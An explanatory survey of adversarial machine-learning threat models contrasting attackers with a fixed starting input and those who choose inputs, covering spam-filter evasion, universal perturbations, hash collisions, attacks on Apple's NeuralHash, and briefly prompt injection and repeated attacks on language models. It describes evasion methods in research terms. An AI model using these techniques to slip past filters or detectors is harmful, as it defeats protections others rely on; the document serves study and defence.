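# Fixed starting input versus attacker-chosen input in adversarial threat models

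## What an adversarial example is and where its starting input comes from

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker builds or picks to make a machine-learning system err, such as an email worded to get past a spam filter or a photograph altered so that an image-recognition program names the wrong object. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could trick a simple filter while leaving the text readable. Many more researchers took up the subject from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make deep neural networks, the dominant technique for recognising images, misclassify a picture.

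A spammer who must get one particular message past a filter, altered or not, works from a fixed starting input, while a spammer who will settle for any message that gets through submits an attacker-chosen input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that dozens of papers on defences analysed an attacker with a fixed starting input but were motivated by threats, including malware, where the attacker is not restricted to one.

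### Classifiers, errors and distances

Most of the systems under attack are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, usually a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Serban, Poll and Visser, in *Adversarial Examples* (2018), write it as a function f: ℝⁿ → {1, 2, …, k}. For a photograph, the numbers are pixel values and the labels are kinds of object. Developers use a learning algorithm to tune the function on labelled training examples, then try it on a test set they kept aside. The classifier's test error is the share of ordinary, unmodified inputs it gets wrong. Test error predicts how often the classifier will be wrong on later inputs only if they are drawn at random from the same source as the test set, and an attacker has good reason to choose inputs that aren't.

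A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to a starting input. Researchers measure its size with a norm, usually one of three. Suppose an attacker changes a three-pixel image from values 100, 50 and 200 to 103, 50 and 196. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, here 2. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 4. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a starting input, so a rule that no pixel may change by more than 8 confines the attacker to an L∞ ball of radius 8. These distances match human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change, but Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images it is a large perturbation in all three norms.

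Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data, and can calculate which small changes push it hardest towards an error. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, while a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, because anyone who wants to fool a malware detector needs a rough idea of what it examines for their changes to have any effect. An attacker's knowledge doesn't determine whether they can choose the input, so a white-box attacker may be limited to a single email while a black-box attacker may be free to send anything.

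### A broad definition and a narrow one

Gilmer and colleagues adopt a broad definition from Goodfellow and others, in which adversarial examples are inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". In their reading, the input must come from an adversary but need not resemble any other input.

Under the narrow definition, which Serban and colleagues trace to Szegedy's paper, an adversarial example is a clean, correctly classified input altered by the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label. An image generated from scratch doesn't qualify, because it has no original to compare it with. Neither does an ordinary photograph that the classifier already mislabels, although an attacker who found one wouldn't need a perturbation. Older spam research didn't generally limit attackers to small changes, and a spammer in those papers might change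 every character of a message.

The narrow definition is appealing partly because it makes experiments easier to run. A picture of a cat that changes very little is still a picture of a cat, so researchers can score thousands of altered images without asking anyone what they show. Outside the norm ball, a person has to check the images. According to Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, early researchers treated norm-bounded examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. The fixed starting input was part of that toy problem because it made measurement easier, and nobody had first shown that real attackers were limited to one.

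### One spam message or any spam message

Security researchers had separated the two attackers well before the narrow definition took hold. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. "Influence" is whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only looks for weaknesses in the trained system. "Security violation" is the kind of harm, either letting hostile inputs through or causing so many errors that the system becomes unusable. "Specificity" is which inputs the attacker cares about, and it ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on a particular input or a small set of them, to indiscriminate attacks, which have a much looser goal such as "any false negative", meaning any hostile input that the system passes as harmless.

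Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) illustrated the axis in *The security of machine learning* with a "shifty spammer" who disguises spam by altering its headers or replacing telltale words with synonyms. The spammer has a chosen message to get past the filter in the targeted version, but has no preference in the indiscriminate version and can modify several campaigns to see which of them evades detection. Sending a large number of trial messages may itself look suspicious, however.

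Both papers describe specificity as a spectrum. In one of the 2010 examples, an attack through the training data, a spammer with a great many variants of one message, any of which would do, counts as indiscriminate. With only three variants, the same spammer would be much closer to the targeted end. The meaning of "indiscriminate" also depends on the attacker's aim: for slipping something through, it means that any one success is enough, while for making a system unusable, it means causing widespread failures, which is a more demanding goal. Only the first sense describes an attacker who gains by choosing the input.

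### Two meanings of "targeted"

The later literature on images uses "targeted" in a different sense. There, an attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Gilmer and colleagues use the word this way, following Papernot and others. An attack can be targeted in Barreno's sense and untargeted in the later one. For example, the attacker may need one specific photograph of a cat to be misclassified but not care which wrong label it gets.

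The conflicting uses of "targeted" probably stem partly from the kind of system each group studied. Barreno and colleagues analyzed only filters with two labels, harmful and benign. Such a filter has only one wrong answer for any message, so "targeted" could refer only to the choice of message. With a thousand labels, an attacker can also choose which wrong answer to cause. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), a paper on attacks through training data, added a separate axis for this choice, "error specificity", and kept "attack specificity" for the question of which inputs must fail. Biggio and Roli adopted both terms and warned in a footnote that the competing usage causes confusion. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of training-data attacks, avoids "targeted" in its main table and labels the columns "sample specific" and "error specific".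 Those labels are clearer, but they have not replaced "targeted".

### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues use the term "action space" for the set of inputs that the attacker may submit. Because a perturbation changes an existing input, they ask whether the attacker chose that input or received it as a random draw from the data. In a footnote, they credit Barreno and colleagues with the same distinction for spam. Their answer has five parts.

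| Action space | Starting input | Condition on the submitted input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | People cannot tell it from the original | No compelling real case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The original content survives, however visible the change | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
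| Non-suspicious input | None given | It appears to a person to be a real input | Innocent-sounding audio that commands a home voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | None given | It carries a payload the attacker needs | Spam, working malware |
| Unconstrained input | None given | None | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

Of the five spaces, only the two perturbation spaces fix the starting input. The difference between content-preserving and content-constrained attacks is the easiest to miss. A pirate who streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it is making a content-preserving attack, because he must show that particular match in a form they can still enjoy. A spammer under a content constraint must deliver an advertisement but may write it in any way that works. In the paper's image example, the content-preserving attacker needs a picture of one particular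 person or animal, while the content-constrained attacker can use a picture of any cat.

The top row has no example because the authors found no convincing case of a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that nobody could detect. In the cases they considered, subtlety helped the attacker but was not essential. Yet well over fifty papers in their survey used rules closest to that row, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may alter it only within a norm ball. The authors were writing in 2018 and allowed that a realistic case might still turn up.

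### Who picks the input, and how far it may change

The five action spaces conflate who picks the starting input with how far the attacker may then change it. In the table, an attacker who is given an input must preserve something of it, while an attacker who is given none may build any input that meets the stated condition. The table has no row for an attacker who can pick any starting input but alter it only slightly.

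Road signs supply all four combinations. Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to misread a stop sign.

- **Given sign, small change.** The attacker must use the sign at one particular crossing and may add only marks too faint for a passer-by to notice.
- **Given sign, large change.** The sign is the same, but stickers and graffiti of any size are allowed as long as people still read it as a stop sign.
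- **Chosen sign, small change.** Any stop sign in the city will serve, so the attacker looks for the one that the cars' software already handles worst and adds a few faint marks. If that sign fails without any marks, the attacker has carried out what Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack.
- **Chosen sign, large change.** The attacker manufactures a new sign, perhaps smaller or in another typeface, that people recognise and the software does not.

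An attacker who is given a starting input may be allowed to change it a lot, but some of its content must survive. Without that requirement, the attacker could replace the input entirely, and the starting point would not matter. Conversely, an attacker who can choose the starting input may have few options. A burglar with three photographs of the householder has more choice than a burglar with one, but far less than someone who can generate faces at will.

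### "Unrestricted" attacks that still start from a given image

The manufactured stop sign comes from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They trained an image generator on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces, then searched its output for pictures that people would label one way and a classifier another. No picture had to resemble an existing one, so the attacker was free on both questions. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) used the word just as broadly in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, where they proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that human judges agree plainly shows a bird or plainly shows a bicycle.

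Later uses of "unrestricted" are often narrower. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest built from 15,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The organisers chose images that the target models classified correctly, and contestants had to modify those images. They could make visible changes but could not substitute a different picture. The scoring included a measure of perceptual distance from the original, mainly to stop contestants from submitting public images that already fooled the models. The organisers conceded that this tactic could succeed very often but called it "meaningless in this competition". The winning team used a norm-bounded attack, searching for the smallest L∞ perturbation of each given image that would work.

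Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a method for testing whether people notice such alterations, found "a lack of precision" in how the literature discusses the term "unrestricted". Their own definition requires a reference image that the model classifies correctly and an altered version that people label the same way and rate as hardly more modified than the original. For simplicity, they say, it excludes images made from scratch, which rules out Song and colleagues' attack. They also attribute the reference image to Brown and colleagues, whose contest rules require none. *VENOM* (2025), which generates adversarial images from text descriptions, applied the word to rotated images, images with altered textures and wholly synthetic images. In many cases "unrestricted" means only that the change has no norm limit, so readers have to check the experimental set-up, not the paper's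 title, to learn whether the attacker also picked the image.

### The distinction in NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy meant to give the field a common language. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no category for who picks the input. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a model misbehave, and it describes control over test data as the ability to add perturbations to that data. Read strictly, this definition is the narrow one without the requirement that the change be small.

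The document's real-world attacks of this kind include more than 80,000 attempts in late 2020 to fool the identity-checking service ID.me, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Not all of these involve a modified test sample, since a borrowed photograph isn't one in any useful sense. The document also keeps both meanings of "targeted". In attacks on a finished model, the word refers to the wrong label the attacker wants, and in attacks on training data, to the particular samples the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

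For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct prompting attacks, which the system's own user carries out, from indirect prompt injection, where hostile text arrives through an outside resource such as a document the system retrieves. The distinction is based on how the text reaches the system, so direct prompting includes both a user who wants an answer to one specific forbidden question and a user who wants any forbidden answer.

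## The two attackers defined, and their counterparts in cryptography

To state exactly what each attacker has to achieve, let f(x) be the label a classifier gives an input x, and c(x) the correct label. Let D be the source of ordinary inputs, such as the mail that reaches one provider, and let A(x) be the set of inputs an attacker may submit when starting from x, such as a norm ball around x.

An attacker with a fixed starting input x wins if some x′ in A(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′). In words, something the attacker may turn x into gets the wrong label. Whether such an x′ exists depends on which x the attacker received, so researchers average over random draws:

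robust accuracy = 1 − Pr[some x′ in A(x) has f(x′) ≠ c(x′)], for x drawn at random from D.

Gilmer and colleagues stress that this figure is an average over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. If a model has a robust accuracy of 90%, one in ten random inputs is still open to attack. The measured figure also tends to be too high, because researchers look for the worst x′ with an approximate search that can miss it.

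An attacker who chooses the input wins by finding any x′ with f(x′) ≠ c(x′) in the set S of inputs that serve their purpose, a condition that doesn't depend on a starting input x. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, define a threat model as a function that takes a given image and returns the images an attacker may replace it with. If the function returns every possible image for every input, the fixed-start condition becomes the free-choice one. Jordan and colleagues exclude that case because they study only attackers under strict constraints.

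The difference between an error existing and an attacker finding it matters more when the attacker chooses the input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, point out that the usual definitions state only that a misclassified x′ exists near x, even though computing it might be infeasible. For a fixed starting input, existence is still informative, because some inputs have an error nearby and others may not. When the attacker can choose any input, existence is almost uninformative, because any classifier with a test error above zero has errors somewhere. The practical question is then how much work it takes to find one.

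### One perturbation for most inputs

A third attacker falls between these two and must commit to a single perturbation before knowing which input it will be added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a vector v, with norm at most ξ, that changes the classifier's label when added to at least a share 1 − δ of images drawn from D. The table compares all three attackers when they are limited to small perturbations.

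| Attacker | Condition, with v no larger than ξ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen input | There is an x, and there is a v, such that x + v fails | One input fails under one perturbation |
| Fixed starting input | For most x, there is a v such that x + v fails | Most inputs fail, each under its own perturbation |
| Universal perturbation | There is a v such that, for most x, x + v fails | The same perturbation makes most inputs fail |

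The condition for a fixed starting input is that most inputs x have a perturbation that succeeds, which may differ for each x. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that succeeds on most x. An attacker who chooses the input needs only one x and one perturbation that succeeds on it. A universal perturbation therefore guarantees success from most fixed starting inputs, which in turn guarantees success for an attacker who can choose the input, but neither implication holds in reverse.

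Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single perturbations that each change an image classifier's labels for most images. To compute a perturbation v, they started with v = 0 and worked through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current v failed to change an image's label, they computed the smallest addition that would, added it to v, and shrank the result back to the permitted size. With no pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of about 250, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed over 30% of the labels on one network.

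The perturbation also carried over between networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed more than half the labels on each of the other five. Training one network further on images with such perturbations reduced the attack's success rate only from 93.7% to 76.2%, measured with a new perturbation computed for the updated network. The networks date from 2016 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the results show that an attacker can do all the computing in advance and then attack inputs they have never seen.

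### The price of resembling a given message

A norm ball has a hard edge: an input is either allowed or not. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used a gradual rule instead. Their attacker has a base instance, the message they would most like to send, and an adversarial cost function a(x) that measures how much worse any other message x would be for them. In the linear version, each feature i of the message, such as the presence of a word, has a price aᵢ, and the cost is the total price of all departures from the base instance b:

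a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost a(x) of any message x that the filter lets through. The black-box attacker learns about the filter by sending it trial messages, called queries. The attacker also starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, which Lowd and Meek consider a modest assumption in most domains.

Suppose a filter adds 4 points for the word "pills", 3 for "free" and 2 for "click", subtracts 3 for "meeting", and blocks any message that scores more than 2. The spammer's base message contains "pills", "free" and "click", so it scores 9.

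- **Every change costs 1.** No single change is enough, since even deleting "pills" leaves a score of 5. Deleting "pills" and adding "meeting" brings the score down to 2, which passes. The minimal adversarial cost is 2.
- **Deleting "pills" costs 5, any other change 1.** A pill seller would rather keep the product's name. The cheapest message that passes now keeps "pills", drops "free" and "click" and adds "meeting", for a score of 1 and a cost of 3.
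- **Every message costs the same.** The message that the attacker already holds, say one containing only "meeting", is as good as any other.

Lowd and Meek remark that in the last case the attacker "need not issue a single membership query". With a constant cost function, the base instance has no influence, so the attacker can submit anything. Few spammers are in that position, since a message that contains only "meeting" sells nothing, even if it passes the filter. A requirement to include the advertisement would correspond to a cost that is flat across all messages that include it and very high for the rest. That cost function isn't linear, so Lowd and Meek's results don't cover it.

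With linear costs, the attacker uses queries to move from a message that passes towards the message they want. Lowd and Meek give an algorithm for the case where features are either present or absent and every change costs the same. It starts from the passing message and undoes its differences from the base message one by one. In the example, the spammer starts with "meeting" alone and restores "click" (score −1, passes), then "free" (score 2, passes). Restoring "pills" gives 6 and removing "meeting" instead gives 5, so the filter blocks both attempts. The algorithm then tries to replace the two remaining differences with a single other one, which takes two more queries and fails. After six queries the spammer has a message of minimal cost. Lowd and Meek proved that, in general, this method finds a message costing at most twice the minimum, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially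 with the number of features.

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of the algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words. One filter was naive Bayes, a common type that adds up a weight for each word. Against it, the median successful run changed 23 words and used 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words to try, it changed 34 words but needed only about 25,000 queries. The attacks rarely changed many more words than necessary, and over half were within 17% of the minimum. They failed in 16.3% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against the other, because the attacker never found a first word that made a difference. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected a spammer with some knowledge of filters to need far fewer queries. Even so, the attacker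 needed thousands of queries to keep the result close to one particular message, which an attacker with no preference among messages could have skipped entirely.

### Who decides the correct label

All of these conditions require someone to supply a correct label. If the perturbation is small, one can assume that the perturbed input has the same correct label as the fixed starting input. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity" and show that three common definitions of a successful attack agree only if the assumption holds and the classifier labelled the original input correctly.

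The definitions compare the classifier's output on the altered input x′ with three different things. Suppose the original input x is a handwritten 3 that the classifier labels correctly, and the attacker closes its loops so that x′ really is an 8.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Classifier reads x′ as 8 | Classifier reads x′ as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Fails | Succeeds |
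| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Succeeds | Fails |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Succeeds | Fails |

Only the error-region definition gives a sensible result in both cases. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree here but differ when the classifier was already wrong about the original input. If it classifies the original 3 as a 5 and still outputs 5 after the change, the attack succeeds under the corrupted-instance definition and fails under the prediction-change one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used prediction change, so their success rates include any image that the network misclassified at first but classified correctly after the perturbation was added. The robustness formula that Gilmer and colleagues found throughout the defence literature uses the true label of the starting input, so it is a corrupted-instance measure.

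Diochnos and colleagues calculated how much the definitions can differ. In one example, a classifier has perfectly learned a rule that accepts a string of random bits only if ten particular bits are all 1. The classifier makes no errors, so no attack can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the prediction-change definition, an attacker can succeed by turning a rejected string into an accepted one, which takes only about five bit flips on average. This counts as a successful attack even though the classifier's new answer is correct. For this reason, they recommend the error-region definition as the default, while accepting that the other two definitions can approximate it when nobody knows the correct label of x′.

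When the attacker chooses the input, there is no original x, so f(x) and c(x) are undefined and only the error-region definition makes sense. Someone then has to establish c(x′) directly. One way is to ask people, as Brown and colleagues did in their bird-or-bicycle contest, but people may disagree about a strange image, and paying them to check thousands of submissions is expensive. Another is to choose a task with an unambiguous answer. An analyst can run a program to see whether it encrypts the user's files, and a phone's face recognition has made an error if it unlocks the phone for anyone but an authorised user.

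### Second preimages and collisions

Cryptographers have long set separate standards for the two attackers. A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of n bits, called its hash. Second-preimage resistance means that an attacker given a message M as a fixed starting input cannot find a different message with the same hash. Collision resistance means that an attacker who may choose both messages cannot find two different ones with the same hash.

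For a well-designed hash function, the attacker can do no better than to try messages one after another. There are N = 2ⁿ possible hashes, so each trial matches the hash of M with probability 1/N, and finding a second preimage takes about 2ⁿ trials on average.

A collision takes far fewer, because each new message can match any of the earlier ones. The second message misses the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third misses both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. After q messages, the probability that no two match is

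(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (q − 1)/N) ≈ e^(−q²/2N),

since 1 − t is close to e^(−t) when t is small. Setting this equal to one half gives q² ≈ 2N ln 2, or q ≈ 1.18 × 2^(n/2). This is called the birthday bound, after the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday. For an even chance that someone shares *your* birthday, you would need to ask 253 people.

With a 256-bit hash, a common length, finding a second preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ trials, and an even chance of finding a collision takes about 4 × 10³⁸. A machine that computed 10²⁴ hashes a second would need about 13 million years for the collision and about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years for the second preimage. Both are infeasible, but with a 128-bit hash the collision would take only about 2 × 10¹⁹ trials, or roughly 20 microseconds on the same machine. Designers who want about 2¹²⁸ trials of protection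 against an attacker who can choose both inputs therefore use a 256-bit hash.

Cryptography also has an intermediate case, in which the attacker has a pool of T messages and needs to match any one of them. This takes about 2ⁿ/T trials, so a pool of a million messages reduces the number of trials by a factor of a million.

The birthday bound has a square root because a collision involves two inputs, and q messages form about q²/2 pairs. This doesn't carry over to classifiers, since a misclassification involves only one input. An attacker who can choose the starting input gains by picking one that the classifier is especially likely to get wrong.

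### SHA-1, broken for one attacker and not the other

SHA-1, a 160-bit hash function from 1995, shows how much the two standards can differ. By the birthday bound, finding a collision should take around 2⁸⁰ operations. In 2005 cryptographers announced a shortcut, and NIST accepted as valid an attack that would take about 2⁶³ operations, which it judged feasible for an attacker with large resources. In February 2017, researchers from Google and the CWI institute in Amsterdam produced two files with the same hash (NIST, *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions*, 2017).

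These collisions are dangerous when one party prepares a document and another signs it. A digital signature normally covers only a document's hash, so an attacker can prepare a harmless contract and a harmful one with the same hash, have the victim sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the harmful one. This works only if the attacker prepares both documents. To match a contract that someone else wrote, a forger needs a second preimage, and nobody is known to have found one for SHA-1.

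Official rules reflect the difference. In *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, a mailing-list thread about an encryption library, a January 2026 reply to Goldman (2026) explained that SHA-1 was still approved for uses in which the attacker has to match a fixed message. NIST plans to remove SHA-1 from its standard by the end of 2030.

### Forging a particular signature or any signature

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) makes the same distinction for digital signatures. A signer produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. In selective forgery, the attacker produces a valid signature for a particular message chosen beforehand. In existential forgery, the attacker produces a valid signature for at least one message but has no control over which, so the message may be nonsense.

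Selective forgery is the counterpart of a fixed starting input, except that the forger picks the message. They must pick it before the attack starts and can't switch to an easier one later, much like a spammer who has already written the advertisement. The "chosen-message" in the paper's title refers to messages that the attacker gets the real signer to sign in the hope of learning something useful, not to the message they forge a signature for.

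Existential forgery can be trivial where selective forgery is hard. In a toy version of the RSA scheme with the public numbers 33 and 3, a signature s is valid for a message m if s³ leaves the remainder m when divided by 33. An attacker can start by picking a signature, say s = 5. Since 125 = 3 × 33 + 26, this is a valid signature for the message 26, which the attacker did not choose and which may be meaningless. To sign a chosen message, say 7, the attacker must find a number whose cube leaves the remainder 7. The answer, 28, is easy to find by trial among 33 numbers, but not when the number used in place of 33 has hundreds of digits.

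Goldwasser and colleagues describe a common remedy of accepting only messages of a special form, such as those ending in a long checksum. A message derived from a random signature will almost never have the right form, so this attack stops working. A content constraint does the same to an attack on a classifier by ruling out most of the inputs the model would misclassify. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that proving a scheme safe from existential forgery is a stronger result than proving it safe from more serious breaks, since an attacker who cannot forge any signature cannot forge a particular one. Likewise, a classifier with no errors anywhere in S has none near any given x in S.

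Claims that a particular signature scheme resists forgery have become less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed finding mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. They did not name the algorithms, but Mozilla understands that at least one widely used public-key system is affected. The definitions of forgery stay the same whichever schemes turn out to be weak.

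### NeuralHash, a hash made from a neural network

Apple's NeuralHash is a good test of the comparison because it is both a hash function and a neural network. Apple announced it in 2021 as a way to detect known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices. It is a perceptual hash, so similar pictures should receive similar hashes, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely when one bit of the message changes. NeuralHash uses a neural network to reduce an image to 128 numbers, then checks which side of each of 96 planes the result lies on. Each check gives one bit of the 96-bit hash.

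Someone who wants to hide an illegal picture has a fixed starting input and must change its hash while keeping its content. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) ran this attack on 10,000 ordinary photographs, using the hashing network from a Mac. They changed the hash of every photograph with alterations that are hard to see, in about five optimisation steps on average. When they altered as few pixels as possible, they succeeded for 98.21% of the images and changed 21.5 pixels on average. These attacks stopped as soon as a single bit of the hash changed, so a detection system that tolerated small differences would still have caught some of the images. But the researchers could also flip more than half the bits of every image's hash, with some loss of visual quality. Mirroring a photograph, which requires no special software, changed 29%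 of the bits on average.

Someone who wants to frame an innocent user has the opposite task of giving a harmless picture the same hash as an illegal one. Struppek and colleagues built a stand-in database from 20,580 photographs of dogs and tried to make each of their 10,000 images match the database hash closest to its original hash. They succeeded for 90.81% of the images, in about 1,200 steps on average. They call this a hash collision attack, but in cryptography it is closer to a second-preimage attack with a pool of targets, because the target hashes already existed. With an ideal 96-bit hash, finding a match in a pool of that size would take about 2⁸² trials.

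Even this attacker had less freedom than a real one might have. The researchers had to use each photograph they sampled, whereas someone framing a user could send any harmless picture. The paper suggests that choosing the input images carefully might raise the success rate further.

The attacks took little computation because a neural network's output changes gradually as the pixels change, so at every step the attacker can calculate which adjustment brings the hash closer to the target. The attacker can't do this with a cryptographic hash, where a near miss is no more useful than any other failure. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, found that NeuralHash is approximately linear, which allowed them to evade detection and produce near-collisions without access to the model's parameters. They proposed a fix based on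 standard cryptography.

### Where the parallel fails

Cryptography and machine learning differ most in how much success they allow an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues count a forger as successful if the chance of forging a signature is at least one over some polynomial in the security parameter k. The user sets k, which determines the length of the keys, among other things. In a secure scheme, no efficient attacker reaches that level of success. If the chance were 2⁻ᵏ, raising k from 128 to 256 would cut it from about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

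A classifier with a test error of 1% fails on one random input in a hundred, and its developers have no security parameter k to raise. Training a better model might halve the error, but an attacker who can choose the input would then need only twice as many random tries. By cryptographic standards, a classifier with a constant error rate is existentially broken before anyone attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them, and rely on the attacker having little financial reason to try.

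A fixed starting input is also much less of an obstacle in machine learning. A forger who has to match a given message faces a search that may be impossible, while Struppek and colleagues needed about five steps to change the hash of a given photograph. For SHA-1, researchers have demonstrated an attack in which the attacker chooses both messages, but nobody knows how to carry out one that starts from a fixed message. For an undefended image classifier, both attacks are feasible and differ only in the effort they take. Machine learning has no counterpart to the birthday bound for calculating in advance how much effort a free choice of input saves, so researchers have to measure it.

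## How choosing the input makes an attack cheaper

The easiest attack on a classifier leaves the input unchanged. In a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues proposed it as a quick check on the rules that researchers set for attackers. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because every one still made mistakes on unaltered test images, and many of the defences had increased the number of such mistakes. An attacker with a fixed starting input can succeed this way only if the classifier happens to get that input wrong.

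Their real-life example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They searched Twitter for posts tagged #NotHotDog and found people who had fooled the app with things like a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These people had no access to the model and presumably no expertise in machine learning. The tweets don't show how many tries the attack took, though, because people tend to post the photographs that fool an app and not the ones that don't.

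Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, took a different view in a subsection of his own. He argued that for security, the share of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than whether its errors are easy to find, happen reliably and recur across many models. A simple one-step perturbation finds an error in most undefended models with very high probability, although the inputs it produces are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible inputs. The two views are compatible. Test error puts an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, because anyone who may submit ordinary inputs can use the test set attack. A cleverer attack may take far less effort.

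### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let e be the classifier's test error, and suppose that each try uses a new input drawn at random from the same source as the test set. A single try fails to find a mistake with probability 1 − e. Two tries both fail with probability (1 − e)², and k tries all fail with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance of finding at least one mistake in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^k.

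If the model's test error is e, the attacker needs 1/e tries on average to find the first mistake. To find one with probability p, the attacker needs ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − e) tries, rounded up. With a test error of 1% and p = 95%, this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 tries.

| Chance that one try succeeds | Average tries needed | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
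| 30% | 3.3 | 2 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

Under a content constraint, the error rate e has to be measured on inputs that serve the attacker's purpose. If a spam filter is wrong about 1% of all mail but lets through 5% of spam, a spammer needs 20 tries on average, rather than the 100 calculated from the overall error rate.

The same formula covers an attacker who can choose among several seeds and then perturb the chosen one. If a model has a robust accuracy of 70%, an attacker has a 30% chance of being able to make it fail on a random seed. With ten random seeds, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a group of people banned from a building want to get any one member past its face-recognition cameras. If each face had an independent 30% chance of getting through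 in some permitted disguise, a group of ten would very probably include someone who could get in, even though any particular member would have only a 30% chance.

A white-box attacker has a copy of the model, so they can privately test thousands of inputs and submit only one that they already know the model will get wrong. The operator never sees the unsuccessful tries. A black-box attacker has to try each input on the live system, where every query takes time and may cost money or give the attacker away. Some queries also carry much heavier penalties than others. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload a pornographic image. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts existing black-box attacks to rely less on the heavily penalized queries, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

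### When the tries are not independent

The formula holds only if the tries are independent, meaning that failing on one input doesn't change the odds on the next. For example, 300 photographs of the same granola bar from different angles are not 300 independent tries.

This mistake is easy to make in experiments. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test of repeated attacks on language models in which one set of results contained a single attempt copied many times. Every stored response was genuine, so nothing looked wrong. The researchers raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, and reran the whole experiment. They recommend counting the distinct responses.

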